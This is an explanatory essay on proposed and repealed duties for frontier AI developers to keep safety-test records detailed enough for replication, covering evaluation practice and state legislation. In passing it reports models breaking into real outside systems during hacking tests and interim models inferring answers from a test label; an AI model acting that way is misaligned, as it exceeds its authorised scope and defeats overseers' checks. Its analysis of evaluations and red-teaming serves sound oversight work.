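# Replication-sufficient record-keeping duties for frontier model safety tests

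## Frontier safety tests and the records they leave

Companies that build the most powerful AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and publish short accounts of the results. Some legislators have proposed a replication clause, which would also require developers to record their safety tests, and keep the records, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure".

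The clause appeared in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's governor signed it into law in December 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but a March 2026 amendment replaced that text, and the version that applies from 1 January 2027 has no such duty. As far as is known, no US state law will contain the clause on that date. Many summaries and some online legal codes still show the old wording, so the clause is easy to mistake for current law.

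Under these state laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A safety test, which developers usually call an evaluation, examines what a model can do, or tends to do, that could cause serious harm. Some tests measure ability, such as whether the model can write a working attack on a web browser or help a person with basic training make a known weapon. Others measure conduct, such as whether the model refuses a harmful request.

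Developers summarise test results in a system card, the document they publish with a model, and base safeguards on those results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, concludes that the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws well enough to reach a level OpenAI calls Critical, and reports that the company strengthened its protections for that reason.

### Who runs the tests

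Developers run most frontier safety tests themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the tests in-house.

Outside testers run some of the other tests, on terms that vary. METR, a research organisation that assesses what AI models can do, examined the later Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement. METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text for the system card. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but both parties still worked on the text that readers see in the card. Sometimes the tester also publishes separately. The security company Irregular set GPT-6 Astra 226 hacking challenges. The model solved 86, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and the system card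 give the same figures, so readers can compare two accounts of these results. Governments also test models, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the most active bodies.

### From transcript to sentence

Hacking tests show most clearly how a test result is produced. Many are capture-the-flag tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network.

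A language model only produces text, so testers add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Scaffolding is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic measured the effect of one scaffold on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. The company ran the test once with a single uninterrupted attempt per trial, and once with a scaffold that prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early without full success. The average rose from 11.80 to 12.61 steps out of a possible 16. The gain is modest, but anyone who repeated the test without knowing about the extra prompt would get the lower number and might not be able to explain the difference.

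Each attempt produces a transcript, the complete stored record of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. Transcripts contain information that scores leave out. In one biology test, OpenAI asked the model to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without telling it how many would. Staff who read the transcripts found that some interim versions of the model had inferred the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true". OpenAI retired the test partly for that reason.

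Safety tests can leave a very large number of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. The search missed a set of relevant transcripts that turned out to contain a fourth incident, and Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million. It could do so only because it had kept the files, but the first search shows that a company can hold a transcript and still fail to look at it.

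The grader is the person, program or AI model that decides whether an answer counts as a success. In a capture-the-flag task, a program can check the flag, but the model may have reached it by a route the test did not intend, so some tests add an AI judge that reads the transcript. On one of these tests, ExploitGym, Anthropic used the model under test as its own judge. Changing the grader can change the score, even for the same transcripts. OpenAI found that the public grader for another hacking test, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably trace an attack to the right flaw, so it replaced the grader with an AI agent.

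Developers then combine the grades into one score and summarize the result in a sentence. In a test on the browser Firefox, Anthropic gave its model 50 categories of crash in version 147 and asked it five times to turn each into a working attack, for a total of 250 attempts. An attempt earned 0 for no progress, 0.5 for control of a processor register (a partial success) and 1 for a full exploit. Claude Mythos 5.1 produced 245 full exploits, or 98.0%. The card's executive summary represents those 250 transcripts only by the test's name, in a list of four tests on which the model "substantially outperforms" the earlier Claude Opus 5.

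The measured gap between two models can depend heavily on what the developer chooses to count. Opus 5 scored 52.4% on full exploits and another earlier model, Mythos 5, scored 88.4%, but the figures are 87.2% and 90.0% when all attempts that earned at least 0.5 are counted. Anthropic published both pairs of figures. If it had published only one, an outsider would have needed the individual grades to calculate the other.

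### What one system card tells a reader

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, describes dozens of tests, some of them thoroughly. The description of Sandbox Bench, an internal hacking test, is more typical. OpenAI explains that the test consists of 22 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model receives the source code of the software it is to attack and proves success by recovering the flag. Astra succeeded on 10 (45.5%) and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. OpenAI also breaks down Astra's ten successes by type of target. It reasonably withholds the names of the software, because all but one of the flaws were not yet public and the makers needed time to fix them.

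OpenAI also leaves out of the passage, without giving a reason, how many attempts the model had at each target, how much time or computing it could use, and what scaffold it ran in. The number of attempts can change the meaning of the result. On one of Irregular's tests, described in the same card, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. "Ten of 22" could be either a count of targets solved at least once or an average success rate.

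McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a checklist of what developers should report about such tests. They wrote it for chemical and biological risks but expect it to extend easily to hacking. Among other things it asks for:

- the number of test items and the method of scoring
- the exact model version, and the safeguards active during the test
- the elicitation techniques
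- the number of runs, with a measure of uncertainty

The Sandbox Bench passage meets the first of these and, in its text at least, not the last.

The record of a safety test needs to specify which version of the model was tested. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with the outer layer of filters switched off, that rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. With the full production safeguards on, the model refused throughout. Both variants were GPT-6.2 Astra, so a record that gave only the name would not distinguish them.

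Readers also often cannot find out what score would have changed the developer's decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the company's model had not crossed the next threshold for biological risk, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what kind of higher number would have crossed it. OpenAI does somewhat better. Its Astra card gives "indicative" thresholds for several biology tests, and the contents list of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that bear on a threshold from "additional informational assessments".

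Fuller system cards would help with much of this, though probably not all. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, even a highly detailed report may not let outsiders replicate a result, since the model version, the scaffold or the test itself may be private. Publishing some details would also help attackers. A duty to keep records requires the developer to hold the material even if it never publishes it.

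### A test with 40 tasks

This example is invented, because real tests have many complications. A developer gives a new frontier model 40 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. The developer has decided in advance that if the model solves six or more (15%), it will add stronger safeguards before release. The model solves five. The developer reports in the system card that the model solved 12.5% of the tasks, below the 15% threshold, and releases it with the ordinary safeguards.

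This run leaves an identifier for the model version, the prompts, the scaffold and its settings, 40 transcripts and 40 scores. With these, an outsider could add up the scores again or read the 35 failed attempts to see whether the grader missed a success. One missed success would reverse the decision. But the outsider could not tell from these files whether the developer had run the 40 tasks only once.

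### Cherry-picking, error and fabrication

Suppose the developer in fact ran the 40 tasks twice, with two different scaffolds. The model solved five tasks with one scaffold and eight with the other, and the developer published only the score of five in the system card. This is cherry-picking, or selective reporting, which means publishing favourable results and leaving out unfavourable ones from the same testing. High scores help a developer advertise a model, but on a test of dangerous ability a low score is the favourable result, because it lets the release go ahead without extra safeguards.

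An error occurs, for example, if the grader rejects a correct flag because of a stray space and the developer reports five when the model solved six. Errors happen in ordinary work, and companies do correct them. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a set of health evaluations because it had found a misconfiguration. Fabrication means inventing or altering data, for instance by reporting scores for attempts that never took place.

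Detecting a scoring error, made-up scores and cherry-picking requires different evidence. Anyone who regrades the 40 stored transcripts has a fair chance of catching the error, and made-up scores will lack genuine transcripts to support them. Cherry-picking can't be detected from the record of the published run, because every transcript in it is genuine and every score is correct. To catch it, an outsider needs the record of the other run, or at least some evidence that it took place.

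Developers can have reasons other than cherry-picking for leaving runs unpublished. They try out scaffolds, abandon runs that crash, and test unfinished versions of a model. Anthropic takes snapshots at various points in training and reports results from the final ones unless it says otherwise. Testers that don't sell models also have to decide which runs to count. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network "in every completed run". That wording is reasonable, but to weigh the result, readers need to know how many runs did not complete, and why.

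It is hard to say how common cherry-picking is in safety testing. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work on one selective practice that bears directly on safety, which is reporting only results from models with safeguards applied. This makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. (Anthropic and AISI both switched the safeguards off for the hacking tests described above.) McCaslin and colleagues take their other examples from tests of general ability, where companies have tried several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their own results with a competitor's outdated scores. For safety tests, they raise this second kind of conduct only as a future possibility.

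## The replication clause in California and New York, from first draft to repeal

The replication clause took its final form in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047. The New York State Senate's RAISE Act, S6953, closely follows that wording. New York's governor signed a late version, the B print, which may omit some details of the earlier A print. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or S8828, removed the clause.

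| | SB 1047 as passed (2024) | RAISE Act, A print (2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must keep | Information on the tests used to assess whether the model could cause critical harm | Information on the tests used in "any assessment" of the model | Information that it redacts from published documents |
| For how long | While the model is available to customers or the public, plus five years | While the model is deployed, plus five years | Five years |
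| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and only after harm or an imminent threat | $10 million | $1 million, but not for failing to keep information |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of that cost, on the same condition | $30 million | $3 million, with the same gap |

### The wording, phrase by phrase

In both states the clause was one item in a list of things a developer had to do before putting a model to use.

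The developer had to record the information "as and when reasonably possible". This phrase mainly concerns timing, in that staff were to write down what they did while they tested, or as soon afterwards as they could, rather than reconstruct the procedure from memory just before release. It also allows for some gaps, so the developer would probably still have met the duty if a crash had destroyed three of the 40 transcripts in the earlier example. But the phrase comes before the word "retain" and most naturally limits only the recording, so a developer that had made a record could not later argue that keeping it was impractical.

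The retention period was the model's working life plus five years. If a developer released a model in January 2025 and withdrew it in January 2028, it would have to keep the records until January 2033. Under California's SB 1047, the working life meant the time during which the developer made the model available for "commercial, public, or foreseeably public use". Under New York's A print, it meant the time during which the model was "deployed", which included the developer's own use of it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance.

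That difference matters for a model that a company uses only in-house, for example to write its own software. SB 1047 required the developer to record the tests before such use, but its retention period is hard to apply to a model the developer never offers to anyone. New York's drafters fixed this problem. For a model that anyone can download, the period might never end, because the developer can't recall the copies.

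The information had to cover "specific tests and test results", so a general account of a testing programme would not be enough. The developer in the example would have to identify the 40 tasks and give the score. But the clause required information *on* the tests and results, which does not obviously mean the raw files. A developer could argue that full instructions for the 40 tasks and the score of five were sufficient, and that it could delete the transcripts.

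The last phrase of the clause required "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Neither bill defined "replicate", which could mean anything from adding up the stored scores again to rerunning the whole test. The clause mentioned third parties only to set the level of detail. Both bills did the same elsewhere, requiring developers to write their safety rules clearly enough for a third party to check whether they had followed them. The clause gave no outsider a right to see the records, though at least one well-informed reader thought it did. Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that "we also get to examine and replicate the safety test results".

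The two versions differed most in the assessments they covered. SB 1047's clause, in section 22603(b)(2), applied only to the assessment required by the preceding paragraph. In it, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. New York's A print, in section 1421(1)(d), covered "any assessment of the frontier model". Read literally, that includes tests with no bearing on safety, such as a comparison of two versions' skill at translation. A court might have read it more narrowly, because most of the act's other duties concern critical harm. This phrase is the one most worth checking in the B print, because a few added words could limit the duty to safety tests.

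### SB 1047: from test plan to test record

The phrase about replication did a different job when Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In that first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), it applied to a plan. Before training a model, the developer had to write a "safety and security protocol", a document on how it would manage the model's risks. The protocol had to name the specific tests, and the results, that would be enough to reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. It also had to describe the testing procedure in enough detail for third parties to replicate it. The developer then had to give a copy to the Frontier Model Division, a regulator that the bill would have created. (A developer could avoid all this if it could determine before training that the model would not come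 close to having such a capability.)

This was close to registration, which means filing a test plan with an outside body before anyone knows the results. In the 40-task example, the developer would have told the regulator in advance which tasks it would use, how it would run them, and that five successes or fewer would count as safe. If it later ran the tasks with two scaffolds and published only the lower score, the regulator could have compared the published result with the plan. The developer could still change the protocol but had to send in the new version within 10 business days, so the regulator would at least have had a record of the changes.

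The phrase stayed in the protocol for at least four months. It was still there in the California Legislature's text of 5 June and in the amended text that accompanied the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The committee's staff summarised the bill in 26 points, none of which mentioned replication, so it was probably not one of the disputed provisions.

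The committee's amendments did remove a related duty. The bill had exempted models without hazardous capabilities. After testing whether a model qualified, a developer had to send the regulator a certification that included "the specific methodology and results of the capability testing". The committee removed both the exemption and the certification requirement.

In August Wiener amended the bill again, replacing the required testing plan with a requirement that the developer record and retain the specific tests before deployment. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the reason in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*: testing "can be an iterative process", and a developer might be unable to specify its tests before training.

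The reason is a good one. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it, and they drop tests that turn out to be flawed, as OpenAI did with the protein test whose label gave away the number of correct answers. But the amendment went further than the reason required. The drafters could have let developers choose their tests after training and still made them write down the plan before the first run. Instead, a developer only needed to have a record by the time it released the model, when it already knew the results. Such a record can show how the developer ran a test, but it's weak evidence that the developer chose the test, or the passing score, before seeing the results.

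The same amendments dropped the proposed regulator. Developers would instead publish the protocol with redactions and let the Attorney General see the full text on request. By then, the protocol only had to identify "a testing procedure". The detail needed for replication had moved into the separate test record, which the bill did not require developers to send to anyone.

Wiener also narrowed the penalties. Calvin explained that developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. This limited early enforcement of most of the bill, but it nearly eliminated fines for violating the replication clause, because a missing test file rarely hurts anyone by itself.

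Some pressure remained:

- The Attorney General could ask a court for an order, although Calvin described the bar for one as high.
- From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether the developer was complying.
- A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance and send it to the Attorney General, with the outcome of the critical-harm assessment.
- A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could weigh the quality of its "documentation".

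On the last point, a developer with poor records had most to fear after a disaster, when somebody would finally go looking for them.

The clause's wording did not change again between the California Legislature's text of 22 August and the version sent to the governor. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

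Newsom then convened a working group to design a different framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In 2025, Wiener followed with SB 53, which became law. It relies on documents that developers publish and omits the replication clause.

### New York's first version

While California was moving away from the clause, New York's legislators took it up. They used the August 2024 version, which required the developer to keep a record rather than file a plan, as the earlier version had. The duty applied to "large developers", companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

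New York's A print had much tougher enforcement than California's SB 1047. It would have let the Attorney General seek up to $10 million for a first violation of the section that contained the clause, without showing that anyone had been harmed. A developer that released a model without keeping its test records would have broken the law on the day of release. Under SB 1047, the same developer would have faced a fine only if something went wrong.

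The A print also barred large developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or regarding the documents that the section required. If the developer in the earlier cherry-picking example had published its score of five in such a document and left out the eight, the Attorney General would have had a fairly direct case based on the omission, provided that it was knowing and material. The Attorney General would still have had to find out about the other run. The replication clause would have helped with that only if the developer had to record that run, which depends on whether the developer "used" it in an assessment.

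### The amendment of 2026

The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. Twenty days later, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced S8828 to replace it. New York's governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it, and the short gap suggests that this happened here. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it became chapter 96 of that year's laws.

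S8828 repeals all of article 44-B of the general business law, which contained the RAISE Act, and replaces it with a new article modelled on SB 53. The new article keeps the old number and name, and both versions have a section 1421 on "transparency requirements". Someone looking up section 1421 of the RAISE Act could therefore find the wrong version with no obvious sign of the mistake.

The legislature's ten findings at the head of the amendment give no reason for dropping the replication clause, and none deals with keeping test records. They concentrate on disclosure. According to the eighth, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them provide "consistent and sufficient" information, so the state needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". The legislature most likely dropped the clause because SB 53 does not have it and New York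 wanted rules a company could follow in both states at once. This is an inference from the text, and it leaves open whether anyone objected to the clause itself.

### Was the clause ever in force?

The clause was probably in force for eight days in March 2026. The original act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March. Nothing in the act delayed the clause further, so on the plain words it applied from that date. The governor did not sign the amendment until 27 March.

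The amendment's effect on the 27th is less clear. It immediately moved the original act's effective date to 1 January 2027, but the repeal of the old article takes effect on the same day as the original act, so that is now also 1 January 2027. The two changes would have been consistent if the governor had signed before 19 March, because the old article would never have taken effect, but instead the legislature postponed a law that was already in force.

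The postponement is best read as suspending the old article, so that neither version applies until 1 January 2027. Otherwise the new date would achieve very little. A lawyer could argue that the old article stays in force until its repeal, which is still to come, and that developers have therefore been under the replication clause since March. A court seems unlikely to accept this, because the legislature plainly meant to delay the act. The late repeal may be one reason some online codes still show the old text.

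The practical stakes are small either way. The duty applied before deployment, so the clearest breach would be a large developer releasing a model during those eight days without having kept adequate test records. To punish it, the Attorney General would have to sue under a text that the legislature has since repealed.

### What the amended law keeps

The new article relies mainly on publication. It puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a frontier model and have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments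 and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can include all of this in a system card. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

In the 40-task example, the developer could meet the publication duty with a sentence or two about the test and its result. The law does not require the developer to keep the test's prompts, scaffold or transcripts.

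The one retention rule that survives covers only redacted information. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 has the same rule. The rule doesn't cover information that was never in the document, so a developer that redacted its scaffold's name from a system card would have to keep the name, but not if it had never mentioned the scaffold.

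This gives developers a mild incentive to leave details out instead of redacting them. The law requires only summaries, which always leave things out. OpenAI, for instance, withheld the names of the software in one hacking test from its GPT-6 Astra card. A regulator could call that a redaction, but OpenAI could argue that it was ordinary summarising, to which the five-year rule would not apply.

The amendment also drops the duty to keep old versions of the safety protocol. The A print required a large developer to retain its full protocol, with the dates of every revision, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The new article requires the developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Outsiders can save copies of what it publishes, so this loss is less serious than the loss of the test records.

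The ban on misleading statements survives in a changed form. A frontier developer may not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. This is broader than the A print's rule in that the Attorney General need not prove that the developer knew the statement was misleading. But the ban no longer includes the word "omissions", and it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that published a score of five and left out a score of eight could still be liable, because a true figure can mislead when a relevant one is left out. It could argue in its defence that it honestly and reasonably considered the run that scored eight irrelevant. Good records would help an honest developer prove this, but a dishonest developer would be harder to catch if it kept none.

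The penalties are a tenth of those in the A print. Section 1427 also limits the violations the Attorney General can penalise to failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report a safety incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. It sets no penalty for failing to retain information, so a developer that deleted redacted material after a year, despite the five-year rule, would risk little under this section.

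### How the duty could return

The new article creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services. Under section 1429, which takes effect with the rest of the article on 1 January 2027, the office may adopt rules to implement the article and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency.

This probably would not let the office restore the replication clause as it stood. The clause required developers to keep information in their own files, whereas reporting and publication mean passing it to somebody else. The legislature had also just removed a retention duty, which would help any company that challenged a rule restoring it. The office could cite its general power to implement the article, but the rule would have to implement something in the article, and the only retention duty there concerns redactions.

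A reporting rule looks more promising. The office could require large developers to report the model version, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the scores for each major safety test. Developers would have to record these details to report them, so the rule would make them keep much of the same information, at least until they filed the report. Enforcement would also be easier because the penalty list includes failing to transmit a required document, though a company might argue that the list covers only documents the article itself requires, not those the office adds. The main drawback is that the state would then hold sensitive details about dangerous tests, which developers could otherwise keep on their own systems.

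Developers could also restore the duty voluntarily through their own frameworks. The Attorney General can penalise a company for breaking its framework, so a promise in it to keep test records in replicable detail would be binding, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. But the framework is not required to include such a promise, and a company that makes one takes on a legal risk that competitors without one avoid. The company could also withdraw the promise later by publishing the change and a justification. This approach would work best if customers, insurers or outside testers asked for the promise.

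Otherwise, restoring the clause would take a new statute. The office could propose one in its annual report to the governor and legislative leaders, which the amendment requires from 1 January 2028 and which must include any changes to the law that the office recommends.

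## What it means to replicate a testing procedure

A legislature that wanted to revive the replication clause should start by defining "replicate", because people use the word for at least four different activities. The invented test from earlier, in which a model solved five of 40 hacking tasks, shows how different they are.

Recomputation means deriving the published figure again from the stored outputs and scores. An outsider can do this without the model by adding up the 40 scores, perhaps after regrading the transcripts, and checking that the total is five.

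Reconstruction means establishing from the records what the developer did, when, and who did it, without rerunning anything. An outsider might learn that two engineers ran the tasks on a Tuesday, on a model version finished the day before, and restarted three attempts that had crashed.

In a re-run, the outsider repeats the procedure on the same model. The model gets the same 40 tasks in the same scaffold and produces 40 new transcripts.

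Independent confirmation means reaching the same conclusion about the model with a different test. A security company might write 60 challenges of its own and also find that the model falls short of the level at which the developer would add safeguards.

### How scientists use the word

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, and replicability as getting consistent results from separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. Under these definitions, recomputation is reproducibility, while a re-run and an independent confirmation are both replication, because a replication may use the same methods or different ones. The report has no separate term for reconstruction.

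It makes more sense to treat a re-run of an AI safety test as collecting new data than as recomputation, because the model is the thing under study and every attempt yields a new transcript. This holds even though a language model is a computer program and a re-run puts the same inputs through the same code.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, gives badges to papers whose results somebody else has obtained again. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a result as reproduced if a different team obtains it with the original team's materials, and as replicated only if that team builds its own. So an outsider who ran the 40 tasks with the developer's files would have replicated the test according to the National Academies, but only reproduced it according to ACM. They differ because the National Academies look at whether the data are new and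 ACM looks at whether the materials are, and a re-run produces new data with old materials. ACM swapped its two definitions in 2020 to match other fields, which made the two bodies agree on recomputation but disagree on re-runs.

People who work on AI use "replication" in different senses. Much like ACM's current definitions, those in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) count a second team's work as replication only if the team deliberately changes the implementation or the whole approach. People who work on AI policy use the word more loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' safety policies partly on the "replication of evaluations by third parties". OpenAI's policy got 25% on that item, partly for promising to work with outsiders who would evaluate its models independently. Such evaluations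 need not repeat any of OpenAI's own tests. Barba (2018) surveyed the use of "reproduce" and "replicate" across many disciplines and found groups using them "in utter contradiction with each other".

Experts are so divided over what "replicate" means that a court could hardly give it a technical meaning. The court would probably use the ordinary English meaning, so replicating a procedure would mean doing it again.

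### Which sense the clause requires

The clause is best read as having required enough detail for third parties to re-run the test. They had to be able to replicate "the testing procedure", which means carrying it out again. Adding up the old scores would repeat only the last step, and running a different test would not replicate the procedure. The version that New York's governor signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), narrows the assessments that count but keeps this wording.

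California's drafters also had another phrase available for reconstruction. Elsewhere in SB 1047, the California Legislature required a safety protocol clear enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The drafters chose a different verb for the test records, so they presumably meant more than checking what had happened. (The signed New York text has no such sentence, so this argument works only for California.)

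The clause did not require the re-run to give the same number. Suppose the model has a one-in-eight chance of solving each of the 40 tasks. A perfect re-run would produce exactly five successes only about 19% of the time, and six or more, enough to trigger the stronger safeguards, about 38% of the time. If the law required a matching number, an honest developer with excellent records would often break it by bad luck. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) separates work that is reproducible in principle, because its methods are sufficiently described, from results that are reproduced when someone repeats the work. The clause's "sufficient detail" requirement applies only to the description.

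A different number can still reveal an error. If the re-run gave 30 successes, chance would not explain the gap, so either the file left out something important or the developer's score was wrong.

The best argument for a broader reading is that the clause, which covered "test results" as well as tests, was presumably meant to let someone check a developer's judgement that a model was safe enough to release. If the developer has deleted the transcripts and a re-run gives a different score, an outsider can't tell whether the model or the grader behaved differently. On this view, the file must also let outsiders recompute the original score and reconstruct the original test. That would be a better law, but it stretches the text, which requires enough detail to replicate the procedure. The argument is strongest for tests graded by people or AI models, because grading is part of the procedure.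 A rule that an answer must be "a serious step" towards a weapon means little without examples of answers that graders accepted and rejected, so the developer might have to keep at least some transcripts.

Even a good written description, like the methods section of a scientific paper, is unlikely to be enough on its own to replicate a test. A developer could argue that it is enough, because New York's act also uses "testing procedure" for something that the safety protocol must describe in detail. But the National Academies judged a methods section insufficient where results come from complex computation on large amounts of data. They also reported that several systematic attempts to recompute published results failed more than half the time, mainly for lack of detail about data, code and workflow. Running a whole test again probably requires even more detail than recomputing a result.

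The developer could also argue that recomputation is all that US officials normally expect. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) require influential information published by federal agencies to be "capable of being substantially reproduced". The Mercatus Center, a research centre, quotes a passage from the guidelines on reproducibility "by qualified third parties", which closely resembles the clause. HUD, the federal housing department, takes the standard to mean that independent reanalysis of the original data by the same methods would give similar results, within an acceptable range of error. Under that reading, the developer in the 40-task example would need to keep only the outputs, the scores and the method of combining them. But the standard applies to analytical results, whereas the clause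 applied to a procedure, and a court would have to ignore the word "testing" to treat them as the same.

### How skilled the third party must be

The clause left "third parties" undefined. The sensible standard is a competent evaluator with no inside knowledge of the developer, much like the "experienced auditor" for whom accountants must document their audits. A file written for laypeople would have to include a course in computer security before they could set up a simulated network to attack. Staff at a rival laboratory are too expert to be the standard, because they run similar tests all the time and could fill gaps in the file with their own habits, which would make it partly their own test.

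Two similar bills, the Michigan Legislature's *artificial intelligence safety and security transparency act* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, call for enough detail for "qualified third parties to replicate the testing". California and New York left out "qualified", probably because the drafters thought it too obvious to state. If the omission were read as deliberate, so that anyone must be able to follow the file, the duty would be impossible to meet for most hacking and biology tests, and courts try to avoid such readings.

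Neither bill defines "qualified". Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) offer one definition in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a proposal for a leading AI research conference. They would expect an auditor to have expertise in the field, independence from the organisation under review and an established process for protecting sensitive information. Only expertise affects how much detail the file needs. It has to be in the particular kind of test, since someone who can run hacking challenges may not know how to supervise a laboratory trial.

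### Giving the file to a stranger

It is hard to tell by reading a file whether it is detailed enough, especially for the people who wrote it. The National Academies point out that a study can involve hundreds or thousands of choices, many of them barely conscious, such as whether to shake or stir a flask. A developer's engineers will also leave out things that seem too obvious to mention.

A practical check would be to give the file to a competent outsider and ask for a re-run. The outsider would have the model and enough computing power, but could not talk to the developer's staff. Wherever the file left something open, the outsider would note the gap and make a reasonable guess. In the 40-task test, for instance, the file might set a limit of two hours per task without specifying whether the clock stops while software installs. The developer's staff would then identify any wrong guesses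 that could have changed a score. If they found none, the file would pass, regardless of the re-run's score.

A developer with dozens of tests would not need to have an outsider replicate all of them. An auditor could choose three or four at random, ideally soon after the original runs, while the engineers still remember enough to fill gaps in the file. Dangerous tests would have to stay on the developer's premises. The main weakness is that the developer's staff decide which of the outsider's guesses about missing details mattered, and they have an obvious incentive to say that none did. The outsider could settle many of these disputes by running the task once with the guess and once with the developer's original setup.

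### Five hard cases

Some tests are difficult or impossible to re-run even with a perfect file.

The simplest case is a model that the developer has withdrawn. The clause required the developer to keep the test records after withdrawal, but not the model itself. If the developer deletes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can re-run the test or try a different one on that model. The developer would still have complied with the clause, because the file contains the required detail. Allison (2019), who served on the National Academies committee, listed obsolete digital materials and inadequate record keeping among the reasons that attempts to reproduce results fail. An outsider could run the procedure on a newer model, which would test whether the file is detailed enough to follow, but not whether the old result was correct.

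An outsider may also be unable to re-run a test alone even while the model is still on sale. Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers to specify which version they tested, and one option they list is a version with relaxed refusals. Customers generally can't use such a version, so the outsider would need the developer's help.

Now suppose the tested model is still available, but the developer graded the answers with another company's AI model, which that company has since retired. The outsider can still add up the stored grades. To re-run the test, the outsider needs a substitute grader and should first try it on the original 40 transcripts. If it agrees with the old grader on 39 of them, it is probably good enough, but if it agrees on only 30, the new score will not be comparable with the old one. The outsider cannot make this check if the developer has thrown the transcripts away.

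Free-form probing, often called red-teaming, has no script. Experts try whatever they think might draw out dangerous behaviour, and each attempt depends on the model's last reply. Sending the recorded prompts again would not repeat the procedure, because the experts would have responded to different replies with different prompts. The developer can record the experts' briefing and skills, the hours they had, their access to the model and how they judged success, so that a comparable group could work under the same conditions. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, developers almost never publish the protocol for this kind of exercise or the reasoning behind its threshold. A developer that has never written these things down would fail the clause on any reading except bare recomputation.

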